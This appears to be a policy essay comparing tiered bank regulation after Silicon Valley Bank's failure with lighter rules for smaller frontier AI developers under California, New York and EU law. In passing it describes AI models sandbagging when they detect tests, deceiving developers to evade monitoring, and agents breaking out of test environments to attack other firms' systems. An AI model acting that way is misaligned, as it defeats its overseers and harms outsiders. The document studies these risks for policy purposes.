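A boundary based on **uninsured deposits** would have caught all three banks. At the end of 2022, these made up at least two-thirds of each bank's deposits, compared with 41% at other large banks. Silicon Valley Bank's share was already nearly 90% in 2021. The measure is also selective, since Jiang and colleagues found that only 1% of banks relied more heavily on uninsured funding than Silicon Valley Bank. It would catch some custody banks, such as State Street, whose clients keep large balances for their daily business, but these are already in the strictest tier.

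**Interest-rate exposure** would have been a useful but less precise measure. At the end of 2021, SVB's parent company held $98 billion of held-to-maturity bonds with an average duration of about four years. A standard test of a three-point rise in rates would have shown a loss of about $12 billion, against equity of roughly $16 billion. The actual risk was greater because homeowners repay low-rate mortgages more slowly when rates rise, which lengthened the bonds' average duration to 6.2 years by the end of 2022.

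A rule based on exposure alone would cover far too many banks, since about 500 had lost proportionately more than Silicon Valley Bank. If it counted only bonds, it would also miss some of the risk at banks like First Republic, whose exposure came largely from low-rate mortgages.

Combining the measures helps, but regulators would have to decide how. If a bank moves up when it exceeds any one limit, as under the 2019 rules, the stricter tier may include hundreds of banks in no real danger. If it must exceed two limits, such as those on uninsured deposits and interest-rate exposure, that tier is much smaller, but a bank can avoid it by falling below either one.

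### How banks could game the measures

Banks could manipulate a measure of interest-rate exposure most easily if regulators let them choose the assumptions. Silicon Valley Bank reduced its measured risk in April 2022 by assuming that its depositors would stay longer. Regulators can prevent this by setting the assumptions themselves, though banks would then look for assets whose risk the formula understates.

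A bank can lower its uninsured share by using a network that splits large deposits among many banks. A company with $10 million could spread it over 40 banks at $250,000 each and have all of it insured. This is partly a real improvement, because the company no longer has a reason to run, but it moves the risk to the FDIC's insurance fund. A bank could also hide both uninsured deposits and growth by asking large customers to move money into investment funds just before the reporting date, so regulators should use averages over the quarter.

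Some gaming of risk-based thresholds would make banks safer. A bank that cuts its uninsured deposits from 75% to 69% of total deposits to stay under a 70% limit becomes slightly less vulnerable to a run, whereas a bank that stays at $99 billion in assets to avoid a size threshold is about as fragile as it would be at $101 billion.

A risk measure also needs to trigger a rule that addresses the same risk. If a high share of uninsured deposits had triggered only the full liquidity coverage ratio, Silicon Valley Bank could have met that ratio without reducing its exposure to rising interest rates. A limit on interest-rate exposure, or a capital requirement that grew with it, would have addressed that risk directly at a bank of any size.

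## Which AI developers get lighter rules, and what are they excused from?

In California and New York, a developer that has trained a very large AI model gets lighter rules if it had $500 million or less in revenue the previous year. It must still publish basic facts about its model and report the most serious accidents. It doesn't have to write a safety framework or assess whether the model could cause a catastrophe, and neither state's act lets officials fine it for breaking the duties it still has. The European Union applies its rules to smaller models and excuses small firms from much less. The developers that get lighter rules in the two states are probably mostly well-funded labs with few paying customers. There is no official measure of how far their models trail the strongest ones.

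### The harms these laws are meant to prevent

A frontier AI developer trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text and computer code, answer questions and do many other tasks. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, as the model processes huge amounts of data. Lawmakers treat the computing power used in training as a rough guide to what a model may be able to do. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion).

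A chip that performs 10^15 useful operations a second would need about 28 million hours to reach 10^26 operations. At a rent of $2 an hour, the training would cost about $56 million. Real costs vary with the chips and how well they run, but a company with few staff and little money won't reach that threshold by accident.

SB 53 targets catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. New York copied this definition. The EU's code of practice covers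 similar dangers and adds the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

### Who owes what

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, last checked against the state code in November, gave 1 January 2027 as the date New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would take effect. The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026.

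| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | "Systemic risk" models, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Upper tier | Revenue above $500 million last year | Revenue above $500 million last year | Companies too big for the simplified route |
| Basic information about the model | Both tiers | Both tiers | Both tiers |
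| Safety framework | Upper tier | Upper tier | Both tiers |
| Catastrophic risk assessment | Upper tier | Upper tier | Both tiers, with a less detailed report from small firms |
| Outside audit | Neither tier | Neither tier | Outside evaluation for both tiers, with exceptions |
| Incident reports | Both tiers, within 15 days | Both tiers, within 72 hours | Both tiers, within 2 to 15 days |
| Fines | Upper tier, up to $1 million per violation | Upper tier, up to $1 million, then $3 million | Both tiers, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

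In California and New York, upper-tier developers must publish a framework explaining how they test for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights from theft and decide whether to release a model. They must follow this framework, and the state can fine them if they don't. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and, usually every three months, send officials a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They have to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but they may report that none were.

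The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* also requires large developers, the state's upper tier, to file a statement about their ownership and contacts every two years and pay a share of the cost of enforcement. The responsible office is in the state's Department of Financial Services, which closed Signature Bank in 2023.

### What is left for the lower tier

A lower-tier developer's transparency report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use, along with a website and a way to contact the developer. Almost none of this information concerns the model's dangers. The developer must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to say anything about that risk.

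A lower-tier developer's most useful duty is to report critical safety incidents. Both states define these narrowly. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer generally has nothing to report, whereas companies that sign the EU code promise to report such a theft within five days. Even if no harm has happened, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But a lower-tier developer has no duty to assess catastrophic risk, so it may not recognise such an incident.

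Penalties in both states apply only to large developers, as Davis Polk also notes about New York. A small lab that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under either act. California partly fills this gap by barring developers in both tiers from retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers, and by letting those employees sue. This may be the most enforceable rule for the lower tier, but it protects only people whose job is to handle the risk of such incidents, and a lab without a framework may employ very few of them. New York's act has no similar section.

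### The EU's simplified route

The EU separates ordinary general-purpose models from those with "systemic risk", which match or exceed the most advanced models and could significantly affect the European market. Providers of ordinary models mainly have to document them and follow copyright law, and many open-source providers are exempt from the documentation. Only a few companies have systemic-risk duties.

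Those companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, wrote its safety chapter, which makes concessions to small and medium-sized companies and to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown that group but still have fewer than 750 employees. Their concessions are modest:

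- A single board member may oversee risk instead of a committee.
- The board can check the company's safety processes itself from time to time, without an internal audit function.
- The executive who monitors risk apparently need not be independent of research and product development, as at a larger company.
- The EU's AI Office may help them meet the requirement for outside evaluators.

The code also lets small companies cut detail from the safety report they send to the AI Office, but only as far as their size and capacity require, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. They still need a framework, a full risk assessment before release, and qualified outside evaluators. Any company may skip the outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it searched properly and found nobody qualified.

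A lab with $400 million in revenue would therefore be in California's lower tier and exempt from the framework, but in Europe it would normally be too big even for the simplified route.

In 2026 the EU amended its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which delays some requirements and simplifies duties for smaller organisations, according to *EU AI Act implementation* from ALFIE, a European research project. The European Commission had proposed linking the delay to support tools for "high-risk" uses of AI and extending some small-company concessions, such as shorter technical documentation, to small mid-caps. Enforcement against general-purpose models started on schedule. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers.

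The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It is too early to tell how the Commission will treat a small firm that uses the simplified route.

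### Why lawmakers spared smaller developers

California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to alert the public to risks from the very most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Its reasoning involves both cost and danger, whereas the EU relied on cost. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 109 Proportionality of monitoring measures by the AI Office* gives the official explanation that simplified compliance should not be excessively expensive for small companies or discourage the use of their models.

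The cost argument is weaker here than it sounds, because a lab that spends $56 million on one training run can afford a few people to write a framework and test the model, just as a $200 billion bank can afford compliance staff. The argument is stronger for outside evaluation. The code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most tests, and for a small lab in a hurry, that delay might be a bigger problem than the fee.

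The argument that smaller companies' models are less dangerous depends on those companies staying behind the frontier. The California legislature doubted that they would, so it treated the exemption as provisional. Another finding in SB 53 is that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that a further law may then be needed.

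The legislature also found that the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, but that some developers didn't report enough. The law therefore requires frameworks mainly from companies that already had them, though these companies now risk a fine if they drop or ignore their frameworks. The companies least likely to have written a framework may be in the tier that is exempt from the requirement.

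Competition plays a smaller part in the text than one might expect. The legislature argued that transparency helps competition. It also planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to help new entrants, but the plan depends on the state finding the money.

### How the rules got lighter before they took effect

New York's first version of the RAISE Act put more developers in the upper tier. It counted a developer as large if the developer had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to A&O Shearman, a law firm. It also covered models made by distillation (training a smaller model on a stronger one's output) if the computing cost exceeded $5 million.

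Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text has the $500 million revenue test and no rule on distillation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level. A first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million, and a repeat violation at most $3 million.

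Hochul had complained about vagueness, and revenue is easier to check than spending on computing. But the change also moved some developers to the lower tier. For example, a lab that had raised $2 billion from investors, spent $300 million on training and earned $80 million from customers would have been a large developer under the first version but is not under the amended one.

California also dropped an audit requirement. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits, but only from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require anyone to be audited.

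Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act still demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus made cosmetic changes and bought time. The rules for general-purpose models are in a different part of the Act, so this objection has little bearing on the simplified route.

### Could Congress replace the state tiers?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and several proposals in Congress would override it. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill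 Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

The draft would widen the gap between tiers at both ends. The largest labs would face audits that neither state requires. If the ban covered SB 53 and the RAISE Act, state law could no longer require smaller developers to report incidents and publish basic information, and press accounts describe no federal duties to replace those requirements.

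House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These objections were mainly about the override of state law and the strength of the federal rules, not where to draw the line between large and small developers.

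*The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes H.R. 9925, a House bill that followed in July, as a possible first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Both chambers had dozens of AI bills by then (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). If a federal duty of care covered small labs, it could matter more to them than any of the state rules.

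### Who is in the lower tier?

A company must have spent heavily on training and earned fairly little to be in the lower tier in California or New York. The most likely members are new labs with generous investor funding and little to sell yet. Non-profit developers could also qualify, though New York exempts accredited universities in the state for academic research.

A small lab inside a large company is in the upper tier, because the $500 million threshold includes the revenue of any company that controls the developer or shares an owner with it. A minority investor's revenue doesn't count unless the investor has control. A start-up partly owned by a large technology company can therefore stay in the lower tier, even if that company supplies most of its money.

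The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing lab can stay in the lower tier long after it has become a large business. Suppose a lab earns $10 million in January 2027 and its sales grow 15% a month:

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the year, $ million | 290 | 1,550 | – |
| Tier | Lower | Lower | Upper |

By December 2028 the lab is earning about $250 million a month and is still in the lower tier. The rule delays the upper-tier duties, much as the four-quarter average and phase-in periods delayed stricter requirements for Silicon Valley Bank.

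Some developers are in neither tier. A company that downloads someone else's frontier model and adds a little training has probably not used enough computing power to reach the threshold. A company that distils a strong model into a smaller one can also stay under the threshold, and New York removed the clause that would have covered such companies.

### How far behind are they?

Neither state measures the gap in ability between lower-tier and large developers' models. Lower-tier developers don't have to publish test results, and New York's register will list only large developers. To meet the compute threshold, every lower-tier developer must have at least started a training run above 10^26 operations, but two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in ability. Revenue is an even weaker guide, because it also depends on customers, prices and marketing.

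A lag can also be too short to matter for long. If a lab's best model is nine months behind the strongest, its September model will be able to do what the strongest could do the previous December. If the December models were dangerous enough to need a risk assessment, the smaller lab's September model probably needs one too, unless society has become better protected in the meantime.

The laws differ on whether a model counts as safer when more capable models are already available. Under the EU code, a developer of any size can skip the security commitments if its model is less capable than one that anybody can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little. California doesn't count a risk from information that people can already find elsewhere, but "elsewhere" excludes other AI models, so a lab can't excuse its model's advice on weapons by pointing out that a stronger model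 gives the same advice.

California's Department of Technology must report by 1 January 2027, and every year after, on whether the definitions still fit. It must consider whether "frontier developer" covers developers at the frontier and whether "large frontier developer" covers those with ample resources, and it must prefer definitions that outsiders can verify. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to pass another act to set a new threshold.

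## How far does the comparison between banks and AI developers hold?

The comparison holds best for supervision and worst for emergency protection. Regulators can measure most of a bank's losses, and a bank's size roughly limits the harm it can do directly. A small AI developer's revenue does not limit the harm its model could do, and tests can miss dangerous abilities. Deposit insurance can stop a bank run, but nobody can recall a model once thieves have copied its weights. Most of these differences make light rules riskier for a small AI developer than for a mid-sized bank. Any lesson from Silicon Valley Bank for tiered AI rules is only as strong as the resemblance between the two industries.

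### Can regulators measure the danger?

American banks file a balance sheet every quarter, and auditors check the accounts once a year. An outsider could have found Silicon Valley Bank's main problem, the unrealised loss on its bonds, by reading the bank's filings.

Dangerous abilities in a model are much harder to measure. Evaluators give the model a task, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and see whether it succeeds. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the evaluators may have asked in the wrong way, or it may have detected the test and not used its full ability. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 uses, evaluators who run 300 tests have a 74% chance of missing it. If customers then use the model a million times a day, it will happen about 1,000 times daily.

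Albert Ziegler, who heads AI at the security company XBOW and tests models before their release, told CNBC about another limit, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese report of the CNBC story. Testing a model from the outside can show whether it can do a dangerous task. To judge the danger of the whole system, evaluators may also need its instructions, tools, permissions and safety controls, and logs of what it tried to do. Even then, a serious risk may appear only under a combination of conditions they never tried.

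Developers have the same difficulty with their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of one of its entry-level researchers. Anthropic's models had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so it based this judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

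Examiners rarely disagree about whether a bank's assets have passed $100 billion, but it can be harder to establish whether an AI developer has crossed a threshold. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

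Banks also depend on uncertain estimates, though. Silicon Valley Bank's managers made its interest rate risk look smaller by changing an assumption about deposits, and the liquidity formula was based on far smaller withdrawals than the bank faced. Regulators make banks hold capital against operational risk, which includes fraud and failed computer systems. Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI*, note that operational risk is harder to measure than the risk of market losses or defaults, and that banks have sometimes resented the requirement for that reason.

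So the difference is one of degree, but it is large. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that finance has widely accepted measures such as value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period, while AI has no agreed measure of safety. The essay treats this as a reason to give supervisors more discretion, because nobody yet knows which fixed rules to write.

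Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had access to its books, but in 2021 they still postponed downgrading its supervisory rating because they thought they lacked enough evidence. Supervisors of an AI company would have weaker evidence and no agreed measure of risk, so they might well wait longer to act.

### Does a small developer do less harm?

A bank's assets are a rough guide to the damage it can do directly, since depositors can't lose more than they put in. An AI developer's revenue gives no similar limit. A lab that earned $80 million last year could release a model that helps criminals carry out a cyberattack causing $5 billion in damage, which the lab couldn't pay for.

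Size is still a reasonable guide to some harms. Suppose a flaw leads a model to give one user in a million dangerous medical advice. A developer with a billion users would harm about 1,000 people, while one with 100,000 users would probably harm nobody. For this kind of harm, lighter rules for small developers make sense for much the same reason as lighter rules for small banks. But if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a single malicious user could cause great harm, and a small developer may have such a user too.

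The computing power used in training is a better guide than revenue to what a model can do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes why this measure suited regulators. For several years, models improved mainly through larger runs of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. These runs need scarce chips and energy, which regulators can track. Researchers had also found "scaling laws" that roughly predict a model's capabilities from the resources used to train it.

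Training budgets become a less reliable guide to danger when developers improve models by other means. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said in October that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A small lab with good software engineers could therefore have a more dangerous product than its training budget suggests. The lab might not know this, since dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly, as Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues warned in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023).

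Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the $500 million revenue threshold in the California and New York laws as a way to exempt smaller companies that are unlikely to produce frontier models. Start-ups dispute that the threshold spares them, according to the law and policy site Lawfare. Both sides focus mainly on the burden on small companies and say little about how capable a low-revenue lab's model might be.

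Size was an imperfect guide to the harm a bank's failure could cause as well. Silicon Valley Bank's assets indicated the direct losses from its failure fairly well, but not the panic.

### Should the rules apply to the firm or the model?

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. Their proposal is the closest to American bank law, which applies its stricter standards to a whole company and doesn't license each loan or bond.

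A rule that applies to the whole firm can cover models that a company uses internally and never sells, and the security of all its model weights. It also doesn't need a new threshold each time developers find another way to improve a model. The EU's rules are mostly based on the model, while California and New York combine the two approaches.

Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, prefers rules for models and compares them to the requirement that every car have seatbelts, which works alongside rules on how people drive. Some harms come from the system itself, and only its developer can fix them. This is a strong argument against regulating only the people who use AI, and Ball and Ramakrishnan could accept much of it. It is also an argument against exempting small developers, since small carmakers have to fit seatbelts too.

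Signature and First Republic escaped most of the stricter banking standards because they had no parent company. A law covering "large developers" would need to define the term carefully, or a lab could likewise avoid the rules through its corporate structure. Even a perfect definition would leave out small developers, so Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach suits legislators who already believe that the danger comes from large firms.

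### How would harm spread?

Trouble spread from Silicon Valley Bank because depositors panicked and other banks held similar bonds. Panic has no close parallel in AI, because if customers lose trust in one AI company and leave, the other companies' models don't become more dangerous.

Many AI products can share a flaw, much as many banks lost money on the same kind of bonds when interest rates rose. Suppose 2,000 companies build customer-service tools on the same model, and somebody discovers a phrase that makes the model reveal private data. All 2,000 tools are vulnerable that day. An auditor who checked any one of them might not notice how many others depended on the same model. This supports strict rules for the developers with the most business customers and lighter rules for a lab whose model is in only a handful of products.

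The ease of stealing and copying model weights is an argument against lighter rules for smaller AI developers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download it in a little over two hours, and each copy would be as capable as the original. Anderljung and colleagues similarly warned in 2023 that it is hard to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. A bank run, by contrast, only moves existing money, and in 2023 much of it went to larger banks.

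A thief gains little by stealing a model if people can already download an equally capable one. The danger is greatest when a small lab's models are nearly as capable as the leaders' but its security lags well behind theirs.

AI can also harm outsiders without any theft. Anthropic disclosed that its agents, models that act on their own through software, had broken out of their test environments three times and attacked other companies' systems (Crosman, 2026, *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks*). Gillespie and colleagues reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urgently summoned bank heads over a new Anthropic model. These cases are good evidence that one company's AI can harm others, but weak evidence about small labs, because both involve one of the largest developers.

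Bank supervisors learned after 2008 that they could miss shared risks if they examined each firm separately. They developed stress tests to measure a bank's exposure to trouble at other institutions, and "horizontal" examinations that study the same question at several banks. The nearest equivalent in AI is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a voluntary review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It included no small labs, so it would have missed a danger common to them.

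### Bank examiners and AI evaluators

The legal scholar Peter Wills has made the most detailed case for bank-style oversight. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, he argues that supervision may be the best way to manage the risks of AI and still leave room for innovation. His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as a government giving its staff both the power to gather information and wide discretion. Wills suggests that supervisors should be able to "prohibit, delay, order modifications to, or undo" the release of a model.

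*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* builds on his work and asks why only banks and nuclear plants have government staff who watch particular firms all the time. Its reasons, which also apply to AI, are that firms learn to satisfy fixed reporting rules without becoming safer, outsiders struggle to understand the firms, conditions change quickly, and accidents are very damaging. The essay adds that the most serious AI risks may arise inside a company, from models it uses for its own research. A check before each public release would miss these risks.

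This kind of supervision takes so many staff that it works only for a small number of firms. In 2014 the Fed had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight most important bank companies. The essay counts between three and six American companies at the AI frontier and accepts that lighter tiers may be necessary if many more catch up. Governments can't put 15 experts in every small lab, and that is a better argument for tiers than the labs' compliance costs, because it doesn't depend on small labs being safe.

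The technology investor David Sacks called a regulatory agency for AI "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. He said models would wait in long queues for approval and the United States would fall behind China, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). His objection applies more to licensing than to supervision, since bank examiners do most of their work while the bank keeps operating. But supervisors with Wills's power to delay a release could also create a queue.

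Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that examiners had not prevented major bank failures and that critics often accuse them of being too close to the banks. She also said that constant supervision is expensive and that large firms can absorb the cost more easily than small rivals. Wills recommends moving supervisors to a different firm at least every five years and making them wait several years before taking a job at a firm they supervised.

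### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer admit outside evaluators, citing bank supervisors as the precedent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun doing this with METR staff. The company explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would show the evidence to outsiders and let them publish conclusions. 春夏冬 (2026) describes the terms in detail in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, written for the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

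| | Resident bank examiners | METR's six staff at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The government | Anthropic, by agreement with METR |
| What they can see | Almost any record | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees, except customer data, legally privileged material and usually the design of its models |
| What they can order | Changes to the business or its managers, limits on growth, even closure | Nothing |
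| What they can publish | Very little, since findings are confidential | Their analysis of risks, incidents and safeguards, after any redactions |

Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as confidential intellectual property, and it decides what falls into them. METR is allowed to say publicly what access it received. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

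Two METR reviews show what deeper access can reveal and how much a company can withhold. In a review published on 20 October, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) was low. It thought this was mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, not because the safeguards were strong. After seeing private examples of worrying behaviour, it concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or cut any part of it, but Anthropic cut nothing.

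Anthropic did use its power to redact in another review, published two weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could speed up its competitors. METR could still give its main conclusions and say where they depended on missing evidence. Readers know that evidence is missing but must rely on METR's account of what it showed.

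Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for its judgment to settle the matter. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, and it acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at those companies. Gyges also argues that Anthropic could send METR's staff away.

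Deborah Raji, who studies AI audits at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNBC that an independent body should decide who is qualified to evaluate, what they may inspect and who must receive their findings. She called an audit without consequences "audit washing". Hill said that if AI companies choose the evaluators, control what they see and can ignore their conclusions, the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department. Anthropic seems to accept part of this criticism. Sarah Heck, its head of public policy, said that the company could not check its own work. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

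The critics are right that METR has none of an examiner's powers, but Silicon Valley Bank is poor evidence that those powers are enough. In 2022 the bank's examiners could have restricted its growth. They had 15 full-time staff working on the bank, about as many as the Fed had assigned to each of the largest banks in 2014, but still hadn't finished an informal agreement when it failed. The 31 open findings against the bank were secret, so depositors and investors could not act on them.

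METR is in the opposite position, since it can warn the public but can't order the company to do anything. Publishing is also safer in AI than in banking, where news that examiners have found serious problems at a bank can start a run. Reporting that a model has weak safeguards doesn't make the model worse, as long as evaluators leave out details that an attacker could use.

Bank supervisors are also becoming more restrained. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that two of the three federal banking agencies have set new standards for warnings and enforcement, meant to focus examiners on serious financial risks instead of paperwork. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap such limits, partly because AI is creating new dangers for banks.

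Banks and AI developers differ most in the lightest tier of oversight. Silicon Valley Bank was in the lightest category for large banks but still had a dedicated team of examiners. Regulators could also act against unsafe practices at a bank of any size. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law requires even the leading developers to have safety practices that match the risks. Small American developers have no resident examiners and, in most cases, no embedded evaluators.

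### What could stop an AI crisis?

A bank run is partly self-fulfilling because depositors withdraw their money when they expect others to do the same. Deposit guarantees and emergency loans can therefore stop a run, though in 2023 they did not calm depositors immediately.

Most AI harm isn't self-fulfilling the way a bank run is, so a guarantee of compensation can't stop it. If a small lab's model has helped someone make a dangerous virus, promising to compensate the victims won't slow the infection. An insurance scheme could still pay for damage that a small lab can't afford. It might also charge careful developers lower premiums, and the industry could cover its costs, as the FDIC is charging other banks for the 2023 rescues.

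If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can respond effectively to an emergency by switching it off, which takes less time than regulators took to close Silicon Valley Bank. But somebody has to notice the problem, and the company has to agree to lose the revenue unless a government can force it to act. The European Commission can now restrict access to a model, which is close to the power that Wills recommends.

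Governments can also act before a model reaches the public. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* states that the Trump administration is regularly preventing the release of frontier models using criteria it has not specified. If so, the United States already has a strong emergency power, but its rules are less clear than those of the systemic risk exception for banks. Developers can't prepare for criteria they don't know. Blocking a release also does nothing about weights that have already been stolen.

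The FDIC also takes control of a bank on the day it fails, so that nobody can steal its remaining assets. A bankrupt AI lab's weights might be its most valuable asset, and its creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder. Labs that depend on investors' money and have few customers are probably the most likely to go bankrupt, and most of them would be in the lower tier.

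## What does the case advise for relaxing rules on lower-tier AI developers?

Lawmakers can reasonably spare smaller AI developers some duties, but Silicon Valley Bank's failure is a warning about how they do it. The best-supported lesson is that firms with lighter rules still need someone to check on them. There is also good support for keeping the reports that show a firm outgrowing its tier, and for making a named official decide when stricter rules return. The case is a poorer guide to where the boundaries between tiers should be. It also shows that delays can be long, since the bank's first stress test was scheduled for three years after it entered its tier. At the latest estimated pace of AI progress, the length of software task that models can finish would grow about a thousandfold in that time. California's law partly follows three of the six lessons below and does not follow the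 other three.

### What relief gets right

The old rules might well not have saved Silicon Valley Bank, since the extra liquid assets they required were a small fraction of what customers tried to withdraw. The Congressional Research Service describes an argument that the ordinary standards for all banks were more likely to catch the bank's problems than the enhanced ones. If so, lawmakers can lift enhanced standards with little loss of safety, provided the ordinary standards work. But hardly any ordinary standards apply to small AI labs.

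Uniform duties can also entrench the largest developers. Suppose a framework, testing and outside evaluation cost $10 million a year. That is 12.5% of revenue for a lab that earns $80 million and 0.05% for a company that earns $20 billion. The small lab might stop training frontier models or sell itself to a larger rival. It could probably afford the $10 million, but its investors may prefer to spend the money on chips.

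Complicated rules are also a burden. Silicon Valley Bank regularly hired consultants to prepare for its new category, and the Federal Reserve found that both the bank and its examiners spent considerable effort working out which rules applied and when. A lab with 50 staff would struggle more. Much of this difficulty came from the tiers' averages and phase-in periods, so it supports simple tiers more than lenient ones.

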